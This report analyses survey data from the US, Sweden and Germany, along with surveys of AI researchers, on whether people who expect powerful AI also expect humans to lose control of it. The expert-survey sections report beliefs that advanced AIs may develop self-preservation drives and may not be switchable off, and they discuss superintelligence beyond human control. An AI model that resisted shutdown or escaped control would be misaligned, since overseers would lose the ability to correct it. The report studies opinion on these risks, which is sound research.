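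In a March 2026 survey of 2,500 US adults, CBS News (2026) found that people who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to say the military shouldn't use it for analysis. Those tasks have little in common besides AI, so such questions must partly measure a general willingness to rely on it.

### Choosing between fears

Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Over half (52%) chose humans using AI, and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

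The question asks people which danger worries them more, not how much each one worries them, so the result doesn't show that only a third of Americans fear AI acting on its own. Suppose 90 out of 100 people are very worried about both dangers, with 60 slightly more worried about misuse and 30 slightly more worried about autonomous agents. The result would be 60 to 30, and the 30 would include only a third of the people who are very worried about autonomous agents.

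Poll and interview responses suggest that some people worry about both criminal misuse of AI and loss of control. CBS News let people report more than one worry, and most worried about AI models acting on their own. In interviews that YouGov carried out in Britain, a man aged 35 to 44 described criminals using AI to imitate a child's voice, then immediately added, "I'm also concerned about the potential loss of control." Quinnipiac's poll would have had to count him as worried about either misuse or loss of control. A single event can also involve both dangers, as when a criminal launches an AI agent that then does things he never intended.

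Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. "Cautious" was chosen by 54%, "concerned" by 47% and "skeptical" by 38%. These add up to 139%, so a good many people chose at least two. If YouGov had allowed only one word each, at least one of these percentages would have been lower, even if people felt no calmer.

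Poll answers depend on the alternative offered as much as on the question format. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in July 2026 that when voters choose which worries them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, they lean towards the economy. In the AP-NORC poll, where people rated each goal separately, human control and protecting workers came out about level, at roughly eight in ten. The two results are consistent because many people care a great deal about both, and if they have to pick, some choose the danger that seems closer, even though they may think losing control of AI would be far worse.

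When people choose the economy or misuse over loss of control as their bigger concern about AI, they are comparing loss of control with two other serious concerns. If a poll paired it with AI-written homework instead, most people would presumably choose loss of control, even if their beliefs about AI were the same.

Offering a middle answer also changes poll results. Roser points out that in a recent Pew survey, 37% of respondents chose the middle answer and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 34% said more good, and its published results include no middle answer. The questions differ in other ways, but the lack of a middle answer probably explains part of the gap.

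The same applies to the Wisconsin statement that AI can only do what humans tell it. A quarter of respondents chose the midpoint. If they had been required to answer yes or no, and everyone else had answered as before, agreement could have been anywhere from 41.5% to 66.7%. The poll could therefore have shown most Americans either agreeing or disagreeing.

### When readers choose themselves

The most direct poll question about whether AI can be controlled comes from one of the weakest samples. In May 2026 *The Epoch Times*, a conservative American newspaper, surveyed its own readers by email and social media and received 1,063 responses. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reports that about 11% believed humans would be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI systems, 69% disagreed, and 20% were unsure or neutral. Most respondents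 also agreed that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it (88%) and that advanced AI will produce other AI systems beyond direct human control (73%).

The question is well worded because it names humans, control and future systems, and asks what people expect. A tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain the 69%, because the pessimistic answer was to disagree. The poll's weakness is its sample of respondents.

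An invented example shows how much uneven response rates can distort a poll. A newspaper emails 10,000 readers, of whom 3,000 expect humans to lose control of AI and 7,000 don't. The worried readers are keener to be heard, so 20% of them reply, compared with 5% of the others. With 600 worried replies and 350 calm ones, the paper reports that 63% of its readers expect humans to lose control, when the true figure is 30%. The usual margin of error for a sample of 950 is about three points, but it covers only random sampling error. Weighting the replies by age or education wouldn't correct the result if both groups had the same mix of ages and education.

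Roser gives an example of how inaccurate open-invitation polls can be. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did.

We don't know how much the Epoch readers differ from other Americans on control. Their views on jobs look fairly typical. Among the readers, 77% thought that widespread AI use was likely to replace jobs and create economic insecurity, and about seven in ten Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would cut jobs. The readers look more suspicious of AI companies. Nine in ten doubted that AI companies seeking profit would reliably choose truth and safety over growth, while 74% of Americans in the September Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The 11% is best read as describing only the readers who replied, which is a reason to put the same statement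 to a random sample.

The Rutgers researchers also used a nonprobability sample, one not chosen at random, but they set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region and then reweighted the results. Their respondents had signed up to take surveys rather than responding to a particular article about AI, so the bias towards people with strong opinions on AI should be smaller, though nobody can calculate it from the data.

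### Outside the United States

Nearly all of these figures are American. The British survey by Cave and colleagues, described earlier, covered people's influence over AI's development and is several years old. Newer international work mostly concerns general hope and fear. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

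Worry about AI seems to be common in countries where many people use it, but no more common among the people who use it most. Within the United States, Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Country averages can mislead about individuals, so the pattern between countries doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it.

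## Do members of the public who expect powerful AI expect to lose control of it?

People who expect very capable AI are probably a little more likely than others to expect humans to lose control of it. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two groups, but researchers in Sweden, Germany and the United States have asked the same people about both beliefs. Their figures rule out some answers and allow rough estimates.

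### The overlap in Sweden

In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) report a survey they ran in Sweden between June and October 2024. They invited 4,046 randomly chosen adults, first online and later on paper, and 1,026 replied. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said it would then picked a date range.

Two of the six come close to measuring whether people expect powerful AI and whether they believe it can be controlled. Among respondents, 28.4% expected computers or robots that can "perform all types of jobs as well as humans", and 33.9% expected "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control".

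All, some or none of the 28.4% of respondents who expected AI to do every job could also be among the 33.9% who expected uncontrollable superintelligence. At least 5.5% of respondents (33.9 minus 28.4) therefore expected uncontrollable superintelligence without expecting AI to do every job.

| If the overlap were… | Expect both | Only human-level AI | Only uncontrollable superintelligence | Neither | Correlation |
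|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as small as possible | 0% | 28.4% | 33.9% | 37.7% | −0.45 |
| what unrelated beliefs would give | 9.6% | 18.8% | 24.3% | 47.3% | 0 |
| as large as possible | 28.4% | 0% | 5.5% | 66.1% | +0.88 |

So the totals alone fit anything from a moderate negative link to a very strong positive one.

The 5.5% may be consistent, because "all types of jobs" is a demanding phrase. Someone can expect AI to outmanoeuvre governments and still doubt that a robot will ever be a good midwife. Wording affects specialists' answers too. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automated only by 2116.

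### Dates

13.1% of Swedish respondents expected human-level AI within ten years and 9.5% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, so at least 3.6% expected human-level AI but not loss of control in that time. About 23% expected each within 20 years. More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence overall only because 10.8% put it more than 20 years away, compared with 5.4% for human-level AI.

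Among people who gave dates for both developments, the dates had a correlation of 0.70, the highest for any pair of the six. Some people must therefore have dated both, but the correlation doesn't show how many. The other pairs also had positive correlations, from 0.37 to 0.59, so part of the 0.70 must reflect a general sense of how fast AI will change things, since people who expect slow change will give late dates for everything.

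Respondents who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, and older respondents tended to expect it sooner, though both correlations were weak (0.14 and −0.19).

### One question for two beliefs

The superintelligence question combines power and loss of control, which limits what its results can show. A person who answers "will not lead to" may think that AI will never become superintelligent, like the accountant in the earlier table, or that it will but humans will control it, like the engineer. The 66.1% figure includes both views.

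The survey didn't ask Swedes whether they expected superintelligence of any kind, so the share of those expecting it who also expected to lose control of it is unknown. If 40% expected superintelligence, then 85% of those who did expected it to be uncontrollable. If 80% expected it, only 42% of them did. The survey could have distinguished these cases by asking separately whether AI will become superintelligent and whether humans could control it if it did.

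### Three kinds of Swede

Fors Connolly and colleagues also ran a latent class analysis. They compared solutions with two to five classes and chose three, although one of their two statistical criteria favoured four. The table shows how many people in each class expected each development.

| | Optimists (46.7%) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
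| Major rise in living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Major rise in unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 11% | 65% | about 11% |

The last figure for the sceptics is an estimate, worked back from the 33.9% for the whole sample.

The ambivalents make up about four-fifths of everyone who expects uncontrollable superintelligence. It is less clear whether they also expect more powerful AI than the optimists do, because Fors Connolly and colleagues left the question about human-level AI out of the analysis. They considered it neutral, while the other five developments are each clearly good or bad. The classes therefore mostly reflect whether people expect good or bad things from AI, and they only loosely resemble the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential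 Risk and P(doom)?* found among experts.

The classes can still be used to estimate how many people who expect powerful AI also expect it to be uncontrollable. Latent class analysis assumes that answers are independent of one another within each class, so the class sizes and percentages are enough to estimate how often any two answers occurred together in the whole sample. For example, optimists who expect medical breakthroughs are 45.0% of the sample, ambivalents who expect them are 34.1%, and sceptics who expect them are 3.7%, for a total of 82.8%. Applying each class's rate for uncontrollable superintelligence gives an estimated 27.6% of the sample who expect both, or a third of those who expect medical breakthroughs. The table below shows the same calculation for the other developments.

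| Development | Expect uncontrollable superintelligence, among those who expect the development | Among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 33% | 37% |
| Major rise in living standards | 28% | 38% |
| Major rise in unemployment | 51% | 22% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 52% | 23% |

The differences are large, though they are estimates and the three-class model fitted one pair of answers poorly. AI would have to be capable either to cure diseases or to put huge numbers of people out of work. Swedes who expected AI to cure diseases were no more likely than others to expect uncontrollable AI, while those who expected it to cause mass unemployment were more than twice as likely. The affect heuristic would produce this pattern if people's beliefs about control follow their feelings about AI.

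An equally simple explanation is that some people agree with bad predictions in general. A question about powerful AI that was neutral about whether the outcome would be good or bad would help separate the two explanations. Of the six questions, only the one about human-level AI came close to being neutral.

Education was the best predictor of which class people belonged to. People with some post-secondary education had 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents. Self-rated knowledge of AI distinguished optimists from sceptics but did not significantly distinguish optimists from ambivalents, so Swedes who thought they knew most about AI were about as divided over control as other Swedes.

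### Germans on human-like AI

An older German survey comes close to providing the missing table. In June 2023 the polling firm Forsa telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over for the German government's press office. Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, one that AI will produce content indistinguishable from human work, which is a modest expectation of its capability, and the other that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the answers with a Bayesian network in *Understanding support for AI regulation*.

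A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each survey question is a box, and arrows join questions whose answers are directly related. Each box has a table of probabilities. For example, an arrow runs from the fear of uncontrollable AI to people's opinion of the EU's planned AI rules. According to the network, 39.8% of Germans strongly held the fear, and 47.8% of those people thought the rules weren't strict enough. Multiplying these percentages gives 19%, the share who both strongly held the fear and thought the rules weren't strict enough. Multiplying along the arrows gives the probability of any combination of answers.

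A computer chose the arrows by searching for the set that best reproduced people's answers, with a penalty for complexity. It repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to find the arrows that kept appearing. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any leading from an opinion to a person's age. Because the data come from a single survey, the arrows don't show what causes what.

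People with strong views either way on whether AI output will be indistinguishable from human work were more likely to strongly fear uncontrollable AI. Half of those who strongly agreed had this fear, as did 44% of those who strongly disagreed, compared with 26% in each of the two middle groups.

| AI output will be indistinguishable from human work | Estimated share of sample | Strongly fear uncontrollable AI | Fear it strongly or somewhat | Chose either end of the fear scale |
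|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 54% | 50% | 76% | 57% |
| Somewhat agree | 33% | 26% | 65% | 33% |
| Somewhat disagree | 9% | 26% | 53% | 39% |
| Strongly disagree | 4% | 44% | 64% | 60% |

I estimated the four groups' shares of the sample. They are the only mix that reproduces the whole sample's answers.

### Fearful doubters, or people who like strong answers

Some people may both doubt AI's abilities and fear it. A nurse who thinks chatbots will stay unreliable might still expect companies to give them so many jobs that nobody can control them. If many Germans think this way, fear of losing control would be high both among people who expect the most from AI and among those who expect the least.

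Alternatively, some people may tend to choose the ends of a scale. They would strongly agree or strongly disagree about AI output, and would also be more likely than others to strongly agree about the fear, whatever they think of AI.

The answers of people who don't fear uncontrollable AI help distinguish the two explanations. If strong answers are a habit, people with strong views on AI output should also reject the fear strongly, and they do. Among those who rejected the fear, 44% of people who strongly disagreed with the statement about AI output and 31% of those who strongly agreed rejected the fear strongly, compared with 29% and 19% in the two middle groups. The same habit appears in the last column of the table, where about 60% of people who gave a strong answer about AI output also gave a strong answer about fear, compared with 33% to 39% of the rest.

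The habit also appears elsewhere in the German data. Among people who strongly agreed that AI will make everyday life easier, 23% strongly feared uncontrollable AI, the same share as among people who somewhat agreed. But only 47% of those who strongly agreed had the fear either strongly or somewhat, compared with 58% of those who somewhat agreed.

Combining the two degrees of fear removes most of the effect of this habit. The share who are afraid then rises from 53% to 65% to 76% as people become surer that AI will match human work. The exception is the group who strongly disagree that it will, at 64%. They are about 4% of the sample, perhaps 60 people, so their figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the gap between them and the "somewhat disagree" group could easily be chance. There may be a few people who strongly doubt AI's abilities and are especially afraid of it, but the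 data can be explained without them.

The remaining link is positive but weak. Scoring each answer from 1 to 4 gives a correlation of about +0.17 between expecting human-like output and fearing uncontrollable AI. This is the most direct evidence I can extract from published figures, but writing a convincing email is far short of superintelligence, and people can fear an outcome they think is unlikely. The survey is also more than three years old. The claim about AI output was a prediction then, and many respondents would now regard it as already true.

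Fear of uncontrollable AI was much more strongly related to other beliefs. The proportion with any such fear rose from 36% among people who strongly disagreed that AI will spread more misinformation to 81% among those who strongly agreed. It fell from 84% among people who strongly disagreed that AI will make life easier to 47% among those who strongly agreed. These differences are about twice as large as those for human-like output. As in Sweden, people's views on control were more closely related to whether they thought AI would be good or bad for them than to how capable they thought it would be.

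### Fear of losing control and support for rules

Forsa also found that nine in ten Germans wanted legal requirements for AI. Asked about the EU's planned rules, 49% called them appropriate, 32% not strict enough and 11% too strict, and 8% didn't know.

Fear of uncontrollable AI was closely linked to the opinion that the EU rules are too lax. Among people who strongly held the fear, 48% held this opinion, compared with 14% of those who somewhat rejected it. Cremaschi and colleagues' index of the strength of the link was 87.7% for this opinion and 0.4% for yes-or-no support for legal requirements.

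The index is a Sobol index. They define it as

S = Var(E(Y | X)) / Var(Y)

where X is the fear and Y the opinion of the rules. In words, it compares how much the average opinion differs between people with different levels of fear to how much opinion varies across everyone. An index of 100% would mean that knowing a person's level of fear was enough to know her opinion of the rules.

The paper's own tables show that fear of uncontrollable AI explains no more than 10% of the variance in what Germans think of the EU's rules, however the four possible answers are scored. Taken at face value, 87.7% would mean that fear almost completely determines those views. The share answering "not strict enough", for example, was 17%, 14%, 28% and 48% as fear increased, and the variance of those four figures, weighted by group size, is 0.020. The variance of a yes-or-no answer that 32% of people give is 0.318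 × 0.682, or 0.217, so fear explains about 9% of the variance in that answer.

The most likely explanation is that the published index divides by only the part of the variation that the network can predict. This would also explain why several indices for legal requirements are too high, all by a factor of about seven. If so, fear of losing control accounts for nearly all the variation the network can predict in who thinks the rules are too lax, but that is only a small part of the total. A third of Germans thought the rules were too lax, and the survey didn't measure most of what distinguished them.

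The tiny effect on support for legal requirements holds up better. Multiplying along the arrows gives support of about 88% among people who strongly reject the fear and 91% among those who strongly hold it. Because nearly everyone supports legal requirements, there is little disagreement for any belief to explain. Even among people who called the EU's rules too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements.

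Beliefs about controllability therefore seem to affect how strict people think AI rules should be, but not whether they think AI needs rules. Both findings are tentative, because 77% of the sample hadn't heard of the EU regulation, so many opinions of it were probably first impressions.

### Smarter than people, but not the end of them

Two months before the German survey, the American think tank Rethink Priorities questioned 2,444 US adults online. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimates that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, including 40% who thought it highly likely. Another 15% thought it not at all likely.

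Far fewer thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction: 9% within ten years and 22% within 50. The same subtraction as for Sweden (67 minus 22) shows that at least 45% of Americans thought AI would probably, or at least quite possibly, surpass human intelligence, but gave extinction within 50 years no more than a slight chance. Some of these people may have expected a milder loss of control, and others may have expected extinction more than 50 years away.

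Elsey and Moss also examined which beliefs were associated with worrying about AI in daily life, using a regression that controlled for the other beliefs and for age, sex, race, region, education, income and party. Expecting AI to do more harm than good had the strongest association, followed by expecting extinction within 50 years. Expecting AI to become more intelligent than people had the weakest association of the three.

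A weak association between worry and belief in superior intelligence, after controlling for expected harm, means that the belief adds little beyond its possible effect on expected harm. Suppose Rosa comes to believe that AI will surpass human intelligence, concludes that it will do more harm than good, and starts to worry. Her belief about intelligence caused the worry. But the regression compares her with people who also expect more harm than good, and they are worried too, so the belief seems to make no difference. Elsey and Moss suggest a different complication, that a question about good and harm may simply capture every feeling people have about AI.

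An estimated 51% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, and 25% opposed one. People who expected more harm, worried more or thought extinction more likely were more likely to support a pause. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one, and they were also less supportive of a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. People who worried more or thought extinction more likely tended to support such an agency, but these associations weren't robust.

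Women were more sceptical than men that AI would become more intelligent than people, but more of them supported a pause. Older adults were much more sceptical than younger ones that AI would surpass people, and less likely to expect extinction, but the oldest group supported a pause the most. Perhaps these groups wanted caution for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as concern about jobs or a general dislike of rapid change.

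### Ratings of 71 possible futures

The German study *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* covers 71 scenarios for the next ten years, which 1,100 adults rated on scales from −100 to +100. These are the average ratings for five of the scenarios.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learns faster than humans | +61 | +35 | +22 | −4 |
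| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +30 | +43 | +10 | −15 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | +49 | +5 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |

On average, Germans thought AI was as likely to be beyond human control as to be more intelligent than humans, though they liked the idea of superhuman intelligence much more. The averages could match without the same people expecting both, as the example of the invented towns showed.

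The study's raw data are open, so the individual answers could in principle show whether participants who expected powerful AI also expected to lose control of it. But each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios, so the chance that one person rated both the scenario about intelligence and the one about control was 15/71 × 14/70, or about 4%. That leaves about 46 people. In a group that small, a correlation would have to be around 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance, and the German telephone survey suggests that the real one may be smaller.

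How likely people thought a scenario was had almost no correlation (0.05) with how favourably they rated it, as loss of control and superior intelligence illustrate. Criminal misuse of AI was among the most expected scenarios and was also the most disliked, while self-driving cars were the most expected and got a mildly positive rating.

The study also compared participants by averaging each person's ratings over the 15 scenarios. Those who thought more of the scenarios would happen tended to see more risk in AI (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14), but their overall judgment of AI was neither better nor worse. This could mean that the people who expect the most from AI include both enthusiasts and worriers, or that each of them is both enthusiastic and worried. When asked to choose one priority for governing AI, 45% of participants picked human control and supervision,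 followed by 13% who picked transparency.

### More recent surveys

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 include questions on both beliefs. The most useful published comparison comes from Bryson Gillette's survey. People who scored high on its test of AI knowledge were more likely than low scorers both to expect superhuman AI and to cite uncontrollability as a reason not to build it. Among high scorers, 67% thought serious harm very likely if developers build advanced AI without proper safeguards, compared with 30% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to think it very likely that expert-level AI would lead to superhuman AI (42% to 20%).

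Self-rated knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Among adults who called their knowledge of AI advanced or expert, 59% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, compared with 67% of the whole sample and 77% of high scorers. They were also far from cautious, with 46% supporting unrestricted development. In both comparisons, the group more likely to expect superhuman AI was also warier, although wariness went with higher scores but lower self-rated knowledge.

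Age fits this pattern too. Adults aged 55 and over were more likely than younger ones to expect superhuman AI (70% against 64%), and they were overrepresented among those who didn't want it developed under current conditions. Sex doesn't fit, since women expected superhuman AI about as often as men (66% against 68%) but were more cautious. In 2023, Elsey and Moss found older people more doubtful than younger ones that AI would surpass human intelligence. The questions differ, though, because someone can expect a company to build "superhuman AI" as the survey described it without having thought about whether AI is intelligent. In any case, the averages of a few groups are weak evidence about individuals.

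In the same survey, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. On another question, 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. These totals imply that between 13% and 49% of respondents both expected superhuman AI within five years and wanted it held back.

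Other researchers have measured concepts related to controllability. *Suspicious of AI?*, a 2025 psychology paper, reports that people who see AI as more autonomous are more likely to believe conspiracy theories about it. Its questions on control ask whether AI makes areas of a person's own life, such as work or family, feel uncontrollable, so they measure personal control rather than technical control of AI.

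*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) randomly varied whether people thought about autonomous or sentient AI, then measured how harmful they thought AI was and whether they supported bans on advanced forms of it. Because assignment was random, any difference in reactions comes from how people were led to picture AI. The experiment suggested earlier could use the same design, varying AI's abilities and then asking about control. Autonomy is a poor substitute for ability in that experiment, because an AI that acts on its own is already partly outside human control.

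*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is probably the survey best placed to fill in the missing table. It asked the same people about loss of human control and about whether AI will be as good as or better than human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years, with a similar question about teachers. The questions about doctors and teachers are narrower than one about "all types of jobs", but they give a date and keep ability separate from control, which the Swedish superintelligence question doesn't. The study was designed to test whether human-like language about AI changes what people say about it. Any cross-tabulation would have to allow for this, because such language could shift both answers at once and create a correlation unrelated to how people reason about powerful AI.

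## Do AI experts link capability and control differently?

Most AI experts seem to link capability and control less closely than the public does. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent advanced AI from doing harm, are an exception. They expect more from current methods than other experts do, and they are much less confident that AI could be switched off.

### Nine statements

Severin Field asked experts about both AI capability and control in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (January 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) replied. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

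Field used a language model to extract AI researchers' objections to the standard arguments about AI risk from 42 earlier interviews, then turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
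| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
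| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The statement about existing methods measures how capable respondents expect AI to become, and the one about turning AIs off measures whether they think it can be controlled. Safety researchers scored more than a point higher than academics on the first and more than a point and a half lower on the second, so the group that expected more from current methods also expected less control.

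Only ten safety researchers replied to the survey, though, and probably only seven rated the statements, because all nine of their average ratings are sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, rounded). If so, none of the seven agreed that we can always turn AIs off, because a single "agree" would have pushed the average for that statement above 1.29. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where Field ran the survey, so they had probably read many of the same authors and discussed them with each other.

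Seven people also have little influence on a sample of about 80. Given the averages and the likely group sizes, the differences between the professions would produce a correlation of only about −0.1 between the two statements across all respondents. The pattern doesn't appear between academics and industry professionals. The industry group expected slightly less from existing methods and was also slightly less confident about the off switch, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

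Individuals' answers show the same pattern as the safety researchers' answers, but weakly. People who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were less likely to think existing methods could produce it (a correlation of −0.31) and more likely to trust the off switch (+0.23). The correlation with trusting the off switch is about as weak as the one among Germans between expecting human-like AI output and fearing uncontrollable AI. The AGI question also partly measures worry, because it includes the words "worth worrying about", so a generally relaxed attitude to AI could lead people both to dismiss AGI as too distant and to trust the off switch.

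### Wanting AGI soon

Field then drew a network that linked two statements whenever their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. The statements formed two clusters. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view thought future AIs would have no goals of their own, the risks were overstated, and misbehaving AIs could be turned off. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

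The tool cluster also wanted AGI sooner. Asked when we should build it, 23% of respondents said as fast as possible, 28% said soon, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 7% said never. Those who said soon gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 for those who said never (only about six people).

Field asked about what people wanted, whereas "short timelines" in discussions of AI usually means a prediction that AGI will arrive soon. Wanting AGI soon had almost no correlation (0.09) with thinking it too far away to worry about. Someone who expects AGI next year may want nobody to build it, and someone who trusts the off switch has a reason to want AGI soon even if he expects to wait 50 years for it. The result therefore doesn't show that experts who expect powerful AI soonest are the most confident about controlling it.

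The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Since 43% of respondents called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have said both. Some experts' written comments fit neither cluster. One thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, which is close to the nurse's view in the earlier table. Another pointed to slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

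### Thousands of machine-learning authors

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* presents the newest, from 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the previous survey, a larger one from October 2023 with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues.

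The researchers who gave the 2047 forecast for human-level AI also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Their median estimate was 5%, and between a third and a half of them gave 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded.

One version of the question asked for the probability that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and the median rose from 5% to 10%. Logically it should be no higher than 5%, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. No individual was being inconsistent, since each version went to a random subset of respondents. The rise is also less significant than it looks, because many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. Still, thinking specifically about loss of control seems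 to have made respondents consider disaster more likely.

This bears on a complaint by Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey doesn't say by what mechanism humanity would die out, what the hypothetical AI could do or when it would exist. When the survey did name a mechanism, estimates went up. His point about capability is harder to answer. A forecast of extinction through loss of control combines several beliefs:

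P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(loss of control, given powerful AI) × P(extinction, given loss of control)

Suppose for simplicity that loss of control always leads to extinction. A researcher who is certain that powerful AI is coming and sees a one in 20 chance of losing control of it will answer the survey with a 5% chance of extinction. So will a researcher who thinks powerful AI has a one in ten chance of arriving and that humans would then have an even chance of losing control. The first resembles the engineer in the earlier table. The second has a view of control much closer to the retired teacher's, but doubts that the AI will ever exist.

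Another of the survey's questions avoids part of this problem by asking how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be. AI Impacts reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. So about a third of all respondents were optimistic on balance but still took the possibility of disaster seriously, which a question with only "hopeful" and "worried" as answers would not have shown.

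Few published figures show whether the researchers who expected human-level AI soonest were also the most worried. In the closest comparison, from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than others did and gave higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. They were also less likely than average to take part, so AI Impacts thinks a perfectly representative survey would have predicted that AI would arrive sooner and be riskier. Within that group, though, the people who expected AI sooner may have been less worried, as in the invented example of people rating reactors and bicycles.

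Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, however, researchers as a group came to expect powerful AI sooner, but the typical researcher did not become more worried about it. The date by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both surveys.

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reposted a survey of experts that they had run in 2012 and 2013. The respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a one in three chance that the later move to superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad. Some later papers have misreported the second estimate as a third of experts expecting a bad outcome. It is a probability, and would be the same if every expert had given exactly one in three.

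### Panels and petitions since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the most regular source of expert forecasts today, surveys scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about timelines, AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, and its effect on people's ability to solve problems and make difficult decisions. None of these questions was about control. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, one of the organisers said the institute usually studies risk in separate projects, with respondents who know the subject well, and promised some risk questions in later waves.

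That is a reasonable way to get informed answers about risk, but it means that different people often make the monthly capability forecasts and the disaster forecasts. The panel therefore does not show whether the two beliefs are related.

Participants in some smaller samples do tend to both expect powerful AI and worry about its consequences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants in a forecasting survey as, roughly, junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040 and think it might have horrible consequences. Epoch AI adds that this combination is fairly common in the AI safety community. Such surveys draw many of their participants from that community, so the combination may be much rarer elsewhere.

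In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that explicitly links capability and control. It warns of a real risk that AI development "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Ten years earlier, researchers were more doubtful about runaway progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

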